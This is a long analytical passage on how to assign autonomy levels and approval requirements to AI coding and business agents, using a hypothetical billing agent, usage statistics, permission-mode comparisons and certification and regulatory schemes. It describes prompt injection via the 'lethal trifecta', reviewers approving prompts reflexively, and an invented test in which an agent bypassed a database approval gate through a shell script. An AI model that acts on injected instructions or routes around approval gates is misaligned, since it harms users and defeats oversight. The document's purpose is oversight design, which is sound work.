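How serious an action's consequences are is separate from whether it can be undone. In the tool calls that Anthropic analysed in February 2026, automatically sending meeting reminders had an average risk score of only 1.7 out of 10, although a reminder can't be unsent. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 4.4, higher than releasing bug fixes to live web applications, at 3.6. Reading a record changes no data, but it discloses information, and that can't be undone.

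Anthropic's August 2026 study of its automatic mode combined reversibility and consequence in one scale of harm. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. For deciding on a user's role it is more helpful to keep the two apart, as in this suggested mapping:

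| Class of action | Example | Who can undo it, and how | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing and reveals nothing sensitive | Reading the code | Nothing to undo | Observer (L5) |
| Easy to reverse | Editing a project file | The engineer, in seconds | Observer (L5) |
| Irreversible but minor | Sending a colleague a status update | Nobody | Observer (L5) |
| Reversible at a cost | Releasing the new code | The engineer, but some customers may already have paid the wrong amount | Approver (L4) |
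| Irreversible and serious | Emailing 200 customers | Nobody, though a correction is possible | Approver (L4) |
| Serious and hard to judge in advance | Migrating live customer records | The engineer, from a backup, losing later changes | Operator (L1) |

The emails and the migration get different roles because the engineer can tell whether an email is right by reading it, while a database command may look correct and still damage records with unusual contents. The engineer therefore has good reason to run the commands personally and check the results along the way. The company in the billing case follows this mapping for the release and the migration, but not for the emails, which its agent sends at L5.

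### When approval is worth the interruption

The mapping doesn't define "minor" or "serious". A simple rule can replace these words with an estimate. The agent should ask for approval when

chance of error × loss that nobody can undo × chance that the reviewer catches the error > cost of asking.

The left side is the average loss that one approval prompt prevents. The cost of asking includes the reviewer's time and the delay to the work. The figures in this comparison are illustrative:

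| | One file edit | 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Loss that nobody can undo | $3 | $5,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer catches the error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average loss prevented | $0.15 | $50 |
| Cost of asking | $2 | $2 |
| Ask for approval? | No | Yes |

The file edit is five times as likely to be wrong, but asking a reviewer about it wastes money, because even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 30 cents per edit. Asking about the emails is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 2% of errors. Both answers therefore hold even if the estimates are quite rough, which matters because a company rarely knows how often its agent will get a new kind of action wrong.

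The rule compares approval only with doing nothing, but another safeguard may be cheaper. If the company's email system held every message for an hour before sending it, the engineer could cancel a bad batch, and much of the $5,000 loss would be reversible.

### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis gives some idea of how often agents take irreversible actions. Claude scored the risk and autonomy of tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. For each score, Claude considered the agent's instructions and the conversation before the call. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant that it was operating independently.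 Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment instead of defining each score.

Most actions had low risk scores, but their autonomy scores varied widely. Small, well-defined jobs such as restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4 for autonomy, while sorting customer service requests scored above 6. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though some trades may have been simulated. Few groups of actions scored high on both risk and autonomy. The clearest example, at 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, involved hidden code for leaking access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests.

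Anthropic also estimated how many calls had some protection:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude often overestimated human involvement, so people probably oversaw fewer calls than these figures suggest. A human in the loop also hasn't necessarily approved the call. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

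The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks because Anthropic sampled individual calls rather than whole jobs, so jobs with many repeated steps count for more. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering. If the billing agent made 300 calls to read, edit and test code and one call to send the emails, sending the emails would account for about 0.3% of its calls but most of its potential harm.

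The figure is more useful for estimating interruptions. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would stop about once in 125 calls, if its work resembled this sample. But it would first have to recognize those actions, and Feng and colleagues warn that reliably identifying consequential actions may be difficult.

### Harmless steps that add up

Judging each action separately can miss harm that several actions cause together. Suppose the email tool sends one message per call, and the possible loss of $5,000 is divided evenly among the 200 customers. Each message then puts $25 at risk, and a prompt would prevent an average loss of 0.02 × $25 × 0.5 = $0.25. Asking costs $2, so the approval rule would let all 200 messages go out unseen. If the tool sent them in a single call, the rule would require approval for the same emails.

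The remedy is to count repeated actions with the same purpose as one action. One prompt for the whole batch costs $2, whereas 200 prompts would cost $400 and prevent only $50 of losses. The company therefore has to decide where an action begins and ends, as it does with tasks. The choice is easier for actions because the software can count messages.

Combinations of different actions are harder to handle. The Model Context Protocol post uses software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, take in content from untrusted sources and send information out. Models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page or an email, so an attacker might get such an agent to send out private data. The billing agent has all three abilities because its ordinary work includes handling customer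 records, searching documentation and sending email. Each of these calls could look harmless by itself.

Rules for actions can depend on what the agent has already done. Once it has read private data, the application could require approval for every call that reaches outside the company. This would catch many dangerous combinations, but the billing agent would also need approval to search the web for documentation. The software still stops the agent at a single action, but the right class for that action depends on what happened earlier in the session. Anthropic couldn't link its API calls into sessions, so its risk scores may miss harm that comes from a combination of actions.

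### Approving without reading

Approval is of little use if the reviewer doesn't read the request, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it reported 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe.

An experiment in the August report provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour the study measured. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

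The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain some of the decline. Even so, the 0.5 in the approval rule looks optimistic for routine prompts. With the measured 13.6%, asking about the emails would prevent an average loss of $13.60 instead of $50, which still justifies a $2 prompt.

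Because of this decline, unnecessary prompts also reduce the value of later ones. If the tester figures applied to the billing engineer, approval of the emails would be worth $17 early in the session and $5 after 50 prompts about file edits. Those 50 prompts would cost $100 in interruptions and reduce the value of the email prompt by $12. The sensible response to approval fatigue is therefore to prompt only for serious actions.

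It may also help to ask users to approve something larger than a single tool call. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people may reject a plan over taste, but they suggest that users engage when the question is worth their attention.

Software can take over some of the reviewing too. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. When an automatic check replaces the prompts, the engineer is less involved and the agent has more autonomy, even if the work becomes safer.

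### Whether an action has a level or only a permission

On some scales, such as Sheridan and Verplank's, a single action can have an autonomy level. The scale from Feng and colleagues is harder to apply to one action. L2 and L3 depend on how the user and the agent plan the work together, but a single tool call has no plan to share. L4 can't always be distinguished from L1 or L2 by looking at one action. An agent that works alone and stops only before emailing customers is at L4, while one that stops before every action is at L1 or L2, yet both would show the user the same request to approve the emails.

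An action is more clearly described as having a permission: the agent may do it, must ask first, or may not do it. The autonomy level belongs to a longer piece of work and depends on the pattern of permissions and on what else the agent discusses with its user. Anthropic's autonomy scores are consistent with this because Claude based them on the surrounding instructions and conversation, even though each score applies to a single tool call.

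Permissions are still very useful to the billing company. It could let the agent read and edit the code, require approval for each release and each batch of customer emails, and block it from the live database. Software can enforce these rules at every call. But the rules would not describe the first step of the repair, in which the agent asks the engineer about priorities. Asking a question needs no permission, so an agent that discussed its plan and one that went straight to work would have the same permissions.

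## Changes of level within one session

An autonomy level lasts only as long as the pattern of permissions and questions it describes. In the billing repair, that pattern changes four times in one session. The times in this timeline are invented:

| Time | Work | Level | What starts this stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Plan the fix | L3 | The agent asks the engineer about priorities |
| 9:10–10:05 | Read, search, edit and test | L5 | The agent has its answers and stops asking |
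| 10:05–10:40 | Migrate the database | L1 | A company rule keeps the agent from changing live records |
| 10:40–10:45 | Deploy | L4 | An approval gate holds the release |
| 10:45–10:50 | Email 200 customers | L5 | The engineer approves the release, and no rule covers email |

The engineer never changes a setting, so these changes come from the agent's behaviour and the company's rules. In general, a level can change in three ways:

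- **The user switches mode.** The engineer could decide halfway through to approve each edit, for example.
- **A rule takes effect.** The agent reaches a kind of action or an environment, such as the live database, where the company wants a different division of roles.
- **The agent stops to ask.** Nothing forces it to, as when it asks about priorities before planning the fix.

A switch by the user is the change most like driving, where a car's owner engages one feature after another. Rules are more predictable than the agent's questions because the company can test whether a rule works, while the decision to ask depends on the model and may differ next time.

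The engineer will notice when the autonomy level falls, because the agent stops and waits, but a rise is easier to miss. At 10:45 the engineer approves the release, and the agent then emails 200 customers without asking. After dealing with the migration and the release, the engineer could reasonably expect a question about the emails too.

### What the modes attach to

Three current coding agents let the level change in all of these ways, but their settings attach to different things:

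| Product | Setting | Choices | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission mode | Manual, accept edits, plan, auto, don't ask, bypass permissions | The session, until something changes it |
| Claude Code | Permission rules | Allow, ask, deny | A class of action |
| Codex | Sandbox mode | Read-only, workspace, full access | The files and network that commands can reach |
| Codex | Approval policy | On request, never, or a choice for each kind of prompt | Mainly requests to leave the sandbox |
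| Antigravity (command line) | Agent mode | Default, accept edits, auto, plan | The session |
| Antigravity (app) | Permission preset | Request review, default, auto, turbo | One project or all of them |

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In "Accept edits" mode, it can change files in the working folder without asking. In plan mode, it researches and proposes changes, but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, but developers had to enable it themselves when Anthropic announced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

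A Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke, but other events also change the mode. When the user approves a plan, the session leaves plan mode and enters auto mode or a mode that requires approval for each edit, depending on which option the user picks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

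The classifier blocks production releases and migrations by default. If the billing company ran its agent in auto mode, the classifier would stop it at steps 6 and 7 even without any company rules. The engineer could allow the release by naming it in a message, but that approval would normally cover only that release. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the L3 planning stage might disappear.

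Codex's level changes mainly when it needs approval to edit files outside its sandbox or use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting Codex edit freely only in folders under version control, where the user can restore earlier versions, and using read-only mode for other folders. The starting level therefore depends partly on whether the user can undo the agent's edits.

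The command-line version of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, has two overlapping settings, Tool Permission and Agent Mode. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* describes Tool Permission, which ranges from "strict", where the agent asks before doing anything except reading, to "always-proceed", where it never asks. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, a guide from October 2026, covers the auto mode that Google added that month, which pauses before irreversible commands but is overridden by always-proceed. A user could therefore select auto mode for its pauses and not get them because Tool Permission, on another line of the same menu, is set to always-proceed.

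None of the settings in the table applies to a task as such. To keep the customer records task at L1, the company has to define it in terms of folders, commands and tools that software can recognize.

### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured turns, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns had grown to over 45 minutes but had become somewhat shorter since mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

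Experienced users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but they may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

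Some sessions with full automatic approval are closer to L3 or even L2 in use, although their design looks like L4 or L5. At L5 the user has only an off-switch, but users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 7% of interruptions, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment.

Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for these stops, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column below adds the closest level on Feng and colleagues' scale:

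| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | L3 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Unclear |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | L3 |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | L4 |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | L4 |

The user was a consultant in 48% of Claude Code's stops and an approver in 23%, so either label alone would misdescribe many of them. These figures are totals across many sessions and don't measure how often both roles occur in the same session. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

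The approval figures predate a change in Claude Code's default settings. In February, Claude Code requested approval for each action unless the user changed the settings, so full automatic approval was a deliberate choice. Sessions now start in auto mode, so a new user may get a fairly independent agent without choosing one.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions. If each turn had the same independent chance of an interruption, then at the February rates new users would interrupt about 19% of four-turn sessions and experienced users about 31%.

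The same study used a classifier to identify who made each important decision. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution. Assigning one level to the whole session would hide this division between planning and execution.

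Changing one setting in OpenAI's Codex can move the user from a frequent approver to something close to an observer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode that keeps the same sandbox but has a separate agent review requests to leave it. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to respond to all 720, or about one action in 14. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven, and only three of the denials led Codex to stop and ask the user.

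### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers have long known that changes of mode can lead to mode confusion, in which a person acts as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Sarter and Woods had airline pilots fly a simulated flight with events that tested their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along its route. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding of it and in their awareness of its modes that could affect their performance in an unusual and urgent situation.

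Sarter and Woods later argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that pilots have more trouble keeping track of the automation's mode when it can change without their immediate input, for example on reaching a preset altitude. The billing agent changes level in much the same way when it finishes asking about priorities and starts work, or when it reaches the live database.

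Claude Code's controls leave room for similar errors:

- In a settings file, the value "default" selects Manual mode, although the default starting mode is now auto.
- Pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode. If a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it, and the agent starts editing.
- A user can type "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will enforce it. But in a long session Claude Code condenses the conversation, which can remove that message and the restriction with it. The session would still be in auto mode, so the mode indicator wouldn't reveal the loss.

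An agent that asks for permission unexpectedly wastes the user's time. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, x43 complains that Google's agent keeps asking for permission in a mode that should approve everything. It is more dangerous for an agent to go ahead when the user expects it to ask first.

The comparison with aviation is limited because an engineer usually has more time than a pilot to notice and undo a mistake. The billing emails are an exception because they go out within minutes and nobody can recall them. The agent could reduce the danger by announcing rises in level as well as falls. For example, after the release it might display a message that it will email 200 customers in ten minutes without asking again.

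### Several degrees of autonomy in one voyage

Regulators of shipping have also had to deal with levels that change partway through a job. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, began reviewing how its rules applied to autonomous ships. It set out four degrees of autonomy for the review and accepted that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. gCaptain, a shipping news site, describes them as follows:

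- **Degree One:** seafarers are aboard, and automated systems support their decisions.
- **Degree Two:** people control the ship from another location, but seafarers are available aboard.
- **Degree Three:** people control the ship from another location, with no crew aboard.
- **Degree Four:** the ship's own systems determine its actions.

These degrees depend on both who controls the ship and whether anyone is aboard. While the ship is in the middle of the ocean, the crew can hand control to a remote operator, but the ship would reach Degree Three only if the crew also left.

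IMO adopted its first safety code for these ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary and took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. IMO doesn't expect a mandatory version to enter into force until 2032. According to gCaptain, the voluntary code covers all four degrees, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) doesn't mention degrees. It defines an autonomous ship as one with technology designed and verified to control actions without human intervention.

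Friedman (2026) gives a similar account in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft of the code. A ship counts as autonomous if at least some of its functions operate without human intervention, even with a crew aboard. On this reading, the function matters more than the ship's overall degree of autonomy. A ship could navigate by itself in open water and return control to a person near port, without any change in its other functions.

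The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, whatever its degree of autonomy, even from ashore. This avoids disputes about who was responsible when the degree changed. However, Friedman points out a tension in the draft, which requires human oversight but also defines autonomy by the absence of human involvement.

A company could make an engineer responsible for a whole session with an agent, however often the autonomy level changed. This would be simple, but fair only if the engineer knew about each change and had a realistic chance to intervene.

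### Detecting where one task ends

Changing the level at the right moment requires something to detect that the agent has moved on to another task. The engineer's messages aren't enough, because a single request covered the whole repair. The agent could announce when it starts each item in its plan. This would be easy for the engineer to follow, but it works only if the agent reports accurately and the plan covers all of the work.

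Software can more reliably detect when an agent first uses a new folder, database or tool. In auto mode, Claude Code already asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside the working folders. This approach can miss a change of task when both tasks use the same resources. For example, after fixing the billing bug, the agent might start rewriting the company's tax calculations in the same folder.

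A second model could compare each action with the user's request. Claude Code's classifier is designed to block actions that go beyond what the user asked for, but most file edits in the working folder skip this check, so it might not catch the tax rewrite either. The classifier could check every edit, but that would add cost and delay.

For the billing company, detection by resource would probably work well enough, because the tasks with the most serious consequences each use a distinctive resource: the live database, the release system or the email tool. A missed boundary between two coding tasks matters less, because the engineer can review the changes before release.

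Permissions can also outlast the task the user granted them for. Google's *Manage agent permissions* describes how users of the agent in Android Studio, a tool for building Android apps, can choose "Allow" for one-time tasks or "Always allow" for repeated ones. If the billing agent had the same options and the engineer chose "Always allow" for a test email to the engineer's own address, the agent could then send the 200 customer emails without further approval. If permissions expired at the end of each task, or at least each session, a missed boundary would more often lead to an unnecessary question than to an unwanted action.

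### Who should bear the risk of a missed boundary

Vendors leave much of this risk with their customers. Anthropic cautions that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. In its documentation for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic also warns that if they pass on an untrusted end user's text as a user message, the system treats it as the developer's own intent and may allow an action it would otherwise deny. Anthropic therefore advises developers to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let an untrusted user use without review.

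This is reasonable where the customer knows more than the vendor. Anthropic can't know which of a company's databases holds live billing records unless someone tells it. But the risk should fall on whichever party could most easily have prevented the mistake, and that isn't always the customer. If the company had correctly set up an approval gate and the software failed to apply it, the vendor should be responsible. If the engineer had bypassed all permission checks against company policy, the engineer would bear much of the responsibility, although the company might have been able to disable that option.

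The engineer has a good excuse for not noticing a silent rise in level. Under SAE J3016, a Level 3 driving feature should alert the person on standby, who doesn't have to keep checking whether the feature still works. By the same reasoning, the billing company should bear the risk of the emails, because it let the agent send them at L5 without arranging any warning that the approvals had ended.

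## The deployment as the unit

The billing company bears the risk of the emails because it decided how to set up the agent. This suggests that the autonomy level could belong to the deployment, meaning the agent as the company has configured it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and other financial firms, defines a deployment more exactly. It identifies a deployment by the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the list of tools, the agent's credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time when this configuration was in force. On a strict reading, a change to any of these creates a new deployment.

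In the billing case, the model is the component a developer trained, which many other companies also use. The product is the agent as its vendor sells it, before the company connects it to anything. The session is the engineer's morning of work. The deployment is the product as the company set it up beforehand, with access to one code repository, the release system and an email account, and with an approval gate on releases. This setup remains in place for every session until someone changes it.

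### The closest counterpart to a driving feature

A carmaker designs a driving feature for stated conditions and is accountable for its level. Of the units considered so far, the deployment is the closest equivalent to that feature. Its tools and environment are known before work begins, and the company that configured it can state what its engineers must do. Zheng and colleagues tie an application's allowed autonomy level to the accountability an organisation is willing to accept for it. A vendor can't make that decision for a customer whose databases it has never seen.

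The ODD's counterpart for general AI systems is less developed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes extending the concept from driving to these systems, and notes that most audits of algorithms assess a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. Hsu and colleagues define an agent's ODD by its use case, data, scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. They list 52 candidate use cases in finance and expect the list to grow.

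They also want the agent to recognize when it is leaving its ODD and then halt, refuse or escalate. A market research agent, for example, should refuse to act on margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money). This is harder for an agent than for a driving feature, which can measure its speed. The agent has to judge from language whether a request still counts as market research, and it may get it wrong. Even in driving, nobody can list every situation within an ODD, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios. Limits that software can check, such as one repository and no live data, are more reliable than a description of the work.

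Hsu and colleagues don't think an ODD is enough for an agent, because agents can do so many more things than a car can. They describe the scope of a deployment D with five entries:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier and O is the ODD. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action that the company permits and prohibits, and C is the set of controls around the agent, such as approval gates and spending limits. The company claims that the agent works reliably within this scope, and a tester can try to disprove each entry. For example, the claim fails if the agent's credentials allow a kind of action outside A⁺.

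The tiers run from T0 (suggestions only) to T4 (no approval at the time of action). As in SAE J3016, each tier also specifies who or what provides the fallback when the system can't continue. At T4, software must block actions outside the agreed limits, and the system must fall back to a tested safe state. The billing company arranged neither safeguard for its emails. The emailing is at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but Hsu and colleagues would probably call it "unprofiled", a status that requires the company to fix the problem, suspend the work or formally accept the risk.

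### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and environment. Their unit is therefore close to a deployment, although they call it an agent. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Specification.** The developer sets out the model, prompts and tools, and the environment in which the agent will work.
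2. **Autonomy case.** The developer assembles evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level "and no higher". The model for this is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context.
3. **Testing.** The developer gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent, and the body runs its own private evaluations. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.
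4. **Issue.** If the agent meets the objectives in the autonomy case, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case. Other developers and agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata.
5. **Renewal.** A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then goes through the procedure again. The body can review minor changes faster.

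One proposed way to measure the level is an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user gives the agent no help in the first round and more in each later round until it reaches a success threshold. The user logs every intervention, and an analyst derives the level from the log. An L1 agent would need five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect. They then give less help if the agent succeeds and more if it fails.

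This method finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate is meant to guarantee that the agent won't act with less human involvement than its level implies. An agent could get a certificate without meeting that guarantee. For example, an agent that never asks anyone before acting and often makes mistakes would fail the first round. If it did well once a user started correcting it, it could get a certificate for L3, even though it would still act without asking outside the test.

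### Renewing the billing agent's certificate

Feng and colleagues give a new database tool as an example of a change that would require renewal. Suppose the billing company had withheld its production database password from the agent, so the engineer ran the migration commands. The company now gives the agent write access and wants it to run migrations itself, but only after the engineer approves the commands. Step 6 would then move from L1 to L4.

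The old certificate no longer applies because the agent's tools have changed. The company, which chose the new configuration, submits a copy of the agent connected to a duplicate database. The new objective in its revised autonomy case is that no command changes customer records without approval. As evidence, the company describes a gate that holds every command the agent sends through its database tool.

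The certifying body sets T at 90% and runs 50 test migrations. These results are invented:

| | No user present | User approves or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Migrations completed | 3 of 50 (6%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Migrations that changed records without approval | 3 | 3 |

The agent misses the success threshold alone and passes it with approvals, so the assisted evaluation puts it at L4. But three migrations went ahead with nobody there to approve them, because the agent had written a script and run it through the shell, which the approval gate didn't cover. A success threshold counts these as completed tasks, even though each one disproves the company's claim.

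A certificate for a maximum level therefore needs a second test with no tolerance for violations. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses this kind of rule, counting a run as compliant with the agent's "operational envelope" only if every step complies. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues would not issue a profile to a deployment that fails a safety requirement, however good its average performance.

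Even finding no violations in 50 independent tests would be limited evidence, because an agent that bypassed the gate in 2% of migrations would have a 36% chance of producing that result (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The company would do better to move the gate into the database, so that the database rejects any unapproved change from the agent's account, whichever tool the agent uses. The certifying body could then inspect the gate instead of relying mainly on test runs.

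The certificate also has to display a level, and a single maximum wouldn't show the change. The deployment was already at L5 because the agent sends the emails without approval, and it would stay at L5 even if the agent also ran migrations without asking anyone. The renewal process would examine the new access, but someone who read only the level on the certificate wouldn't learn of it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for task-specific certification for a similar reason, since permission to compare products shouldn't authorise an agent to pay for one.

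It is also unclear what happens while the company waits. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) outlines its own scheme for certifying agents but acknowledges that the scheme has no formal protocol for re-certification, emergency revocation or grace periods. Feng and colleagues leave the same questions open. The cautious course is to keep the old configuration, without write access, until the new certificate arrives.

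### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies risk instead of autonomy, but it also needs a unit. It regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A system can count as high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use that the Act lists in one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment or law enforcement.

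A system's intended purpose is the use its provider (usually the vendor) intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents and marketing. It resembles an operational design domain (ODD) because the provider states in advance what the system is for. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to product safety law and notes that it fits badly with systems that have no specific purpose.

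Official guidance has addressed agents only gradually. In a list of answers that predates its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission said that agents are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply. The Commission called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are more specific about systems with an open purpose. Suppose the billing company starts using its agent to screen job applicants, which is a listed use. Who has to meet the provider's obligations depends on how the vendor presented the product:

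- If the vendor offers the agent for all kinds of office work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. The product is high-risk, and the vendor has the obligations.
- If the vendor excludes recruitment in its terms of service but its advertising promotes that use, the exclusion doesn't count, and the result is the same.
- If the vendor clearly limits the agent to software work in all its materials, the company has changed the intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations itself.

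The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT, because the user decides what to do with it. This view fits the draft guidelines best in the last of these situations. In the others, the Commission starts from the vendor's description of the tool. This gives vendors a reason to narrow their descriptions, and it shifts responsibility to the deploying company when it goes beyond them.

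The Act's unit is therefore somewhere between a product and a deployment. A company can't work out an agent's legal category from its autonomy level, or its autonomy level from its legal category. According to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, although it can help a provider show that a system qualifies for the exemption for narrow or preparatory work. An agent that ranks applicants for a recruiter to consider could be high-risk at L1. The billing emails probably aren't high-risk even at L5, because correcting a company's charges is not a listed use.

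The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The rules for the listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models has begun. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

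### Mixed deployments, changed settings and frequent updates

The most serious objection to using the deployment as the unit is that its autonomy levels can be as mixed as the agent's. The billing deployment ranges from L1 to L5, so it fails the requirement that a unit have one level throughout. The problem is worse for platforms on which employees build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on one platform, and that a platform at the payments company Stripe connects an agent service to over a thousand skills and tools. They conclude that a single profile for such a platform would be "too broad to bind anything".

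Their solution is to give the platform a ceiling and each agent on it a separate profile. The ceiling limits what any session can do without passing a stated gate. One session that exceeds it disproves the platform's claim and voids the profile of every agent that relies on that claim. A ceiling helps contain agents but, like the L5 on the billing certificate, it doesn't describe the user's role in any of them.

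Users can also change settings after someone has assigned the level. If the level is a maximum, it still holds if an engineer chooses to approve more actions than necessary. To keep users from exceeding it, the company has to lock the settings that would allow more autonomy. It should also set them explicitly, because a vendor can change a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's starting mode.

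A user's habits can also make the assigned level inaccurate. At Hsu and colleagues' tier T2, a person approves every material action. If the logs show that people approve reflexively, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the deployment as T3, whatever its settings require. They suggest checking for this by occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

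In SAE J3016, by contrast, people's behaviour doesn't change a feature's level. That works better when people need to know the level in advance, because otherwise the same deployment could be at T2 with a careful engineer and T3 with a tired one. The logs are still worth checking for reflexive approval, and a company that finds it should treat it as a fault in the deployment and stop citing the approvals as a safeguard.

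Frequent updates can also leave an agent running without a valid certificate. Suppose the company makes a relevant change every 30 days and keeps the updated agent running during each review. If renewal takes 10 days, the agent lacks a valid certificate a third of the time, and if it takes 30 days, the agent never has one. Waiting for each certificate before deploying an update would prevent this, but it could delay a security fix, and the company may not control when its vendor updates the model.

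Not every update needs a full review. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that require some retesting and changes that don't affect the claim. They also propose three levels of assurance, in which the company compiles a profile from its own documents and settings, tests the deployment itself, or has an independent assessor test it. The company could repeat the first after almost any update, but the profile would record only what the company believes it has deployed.

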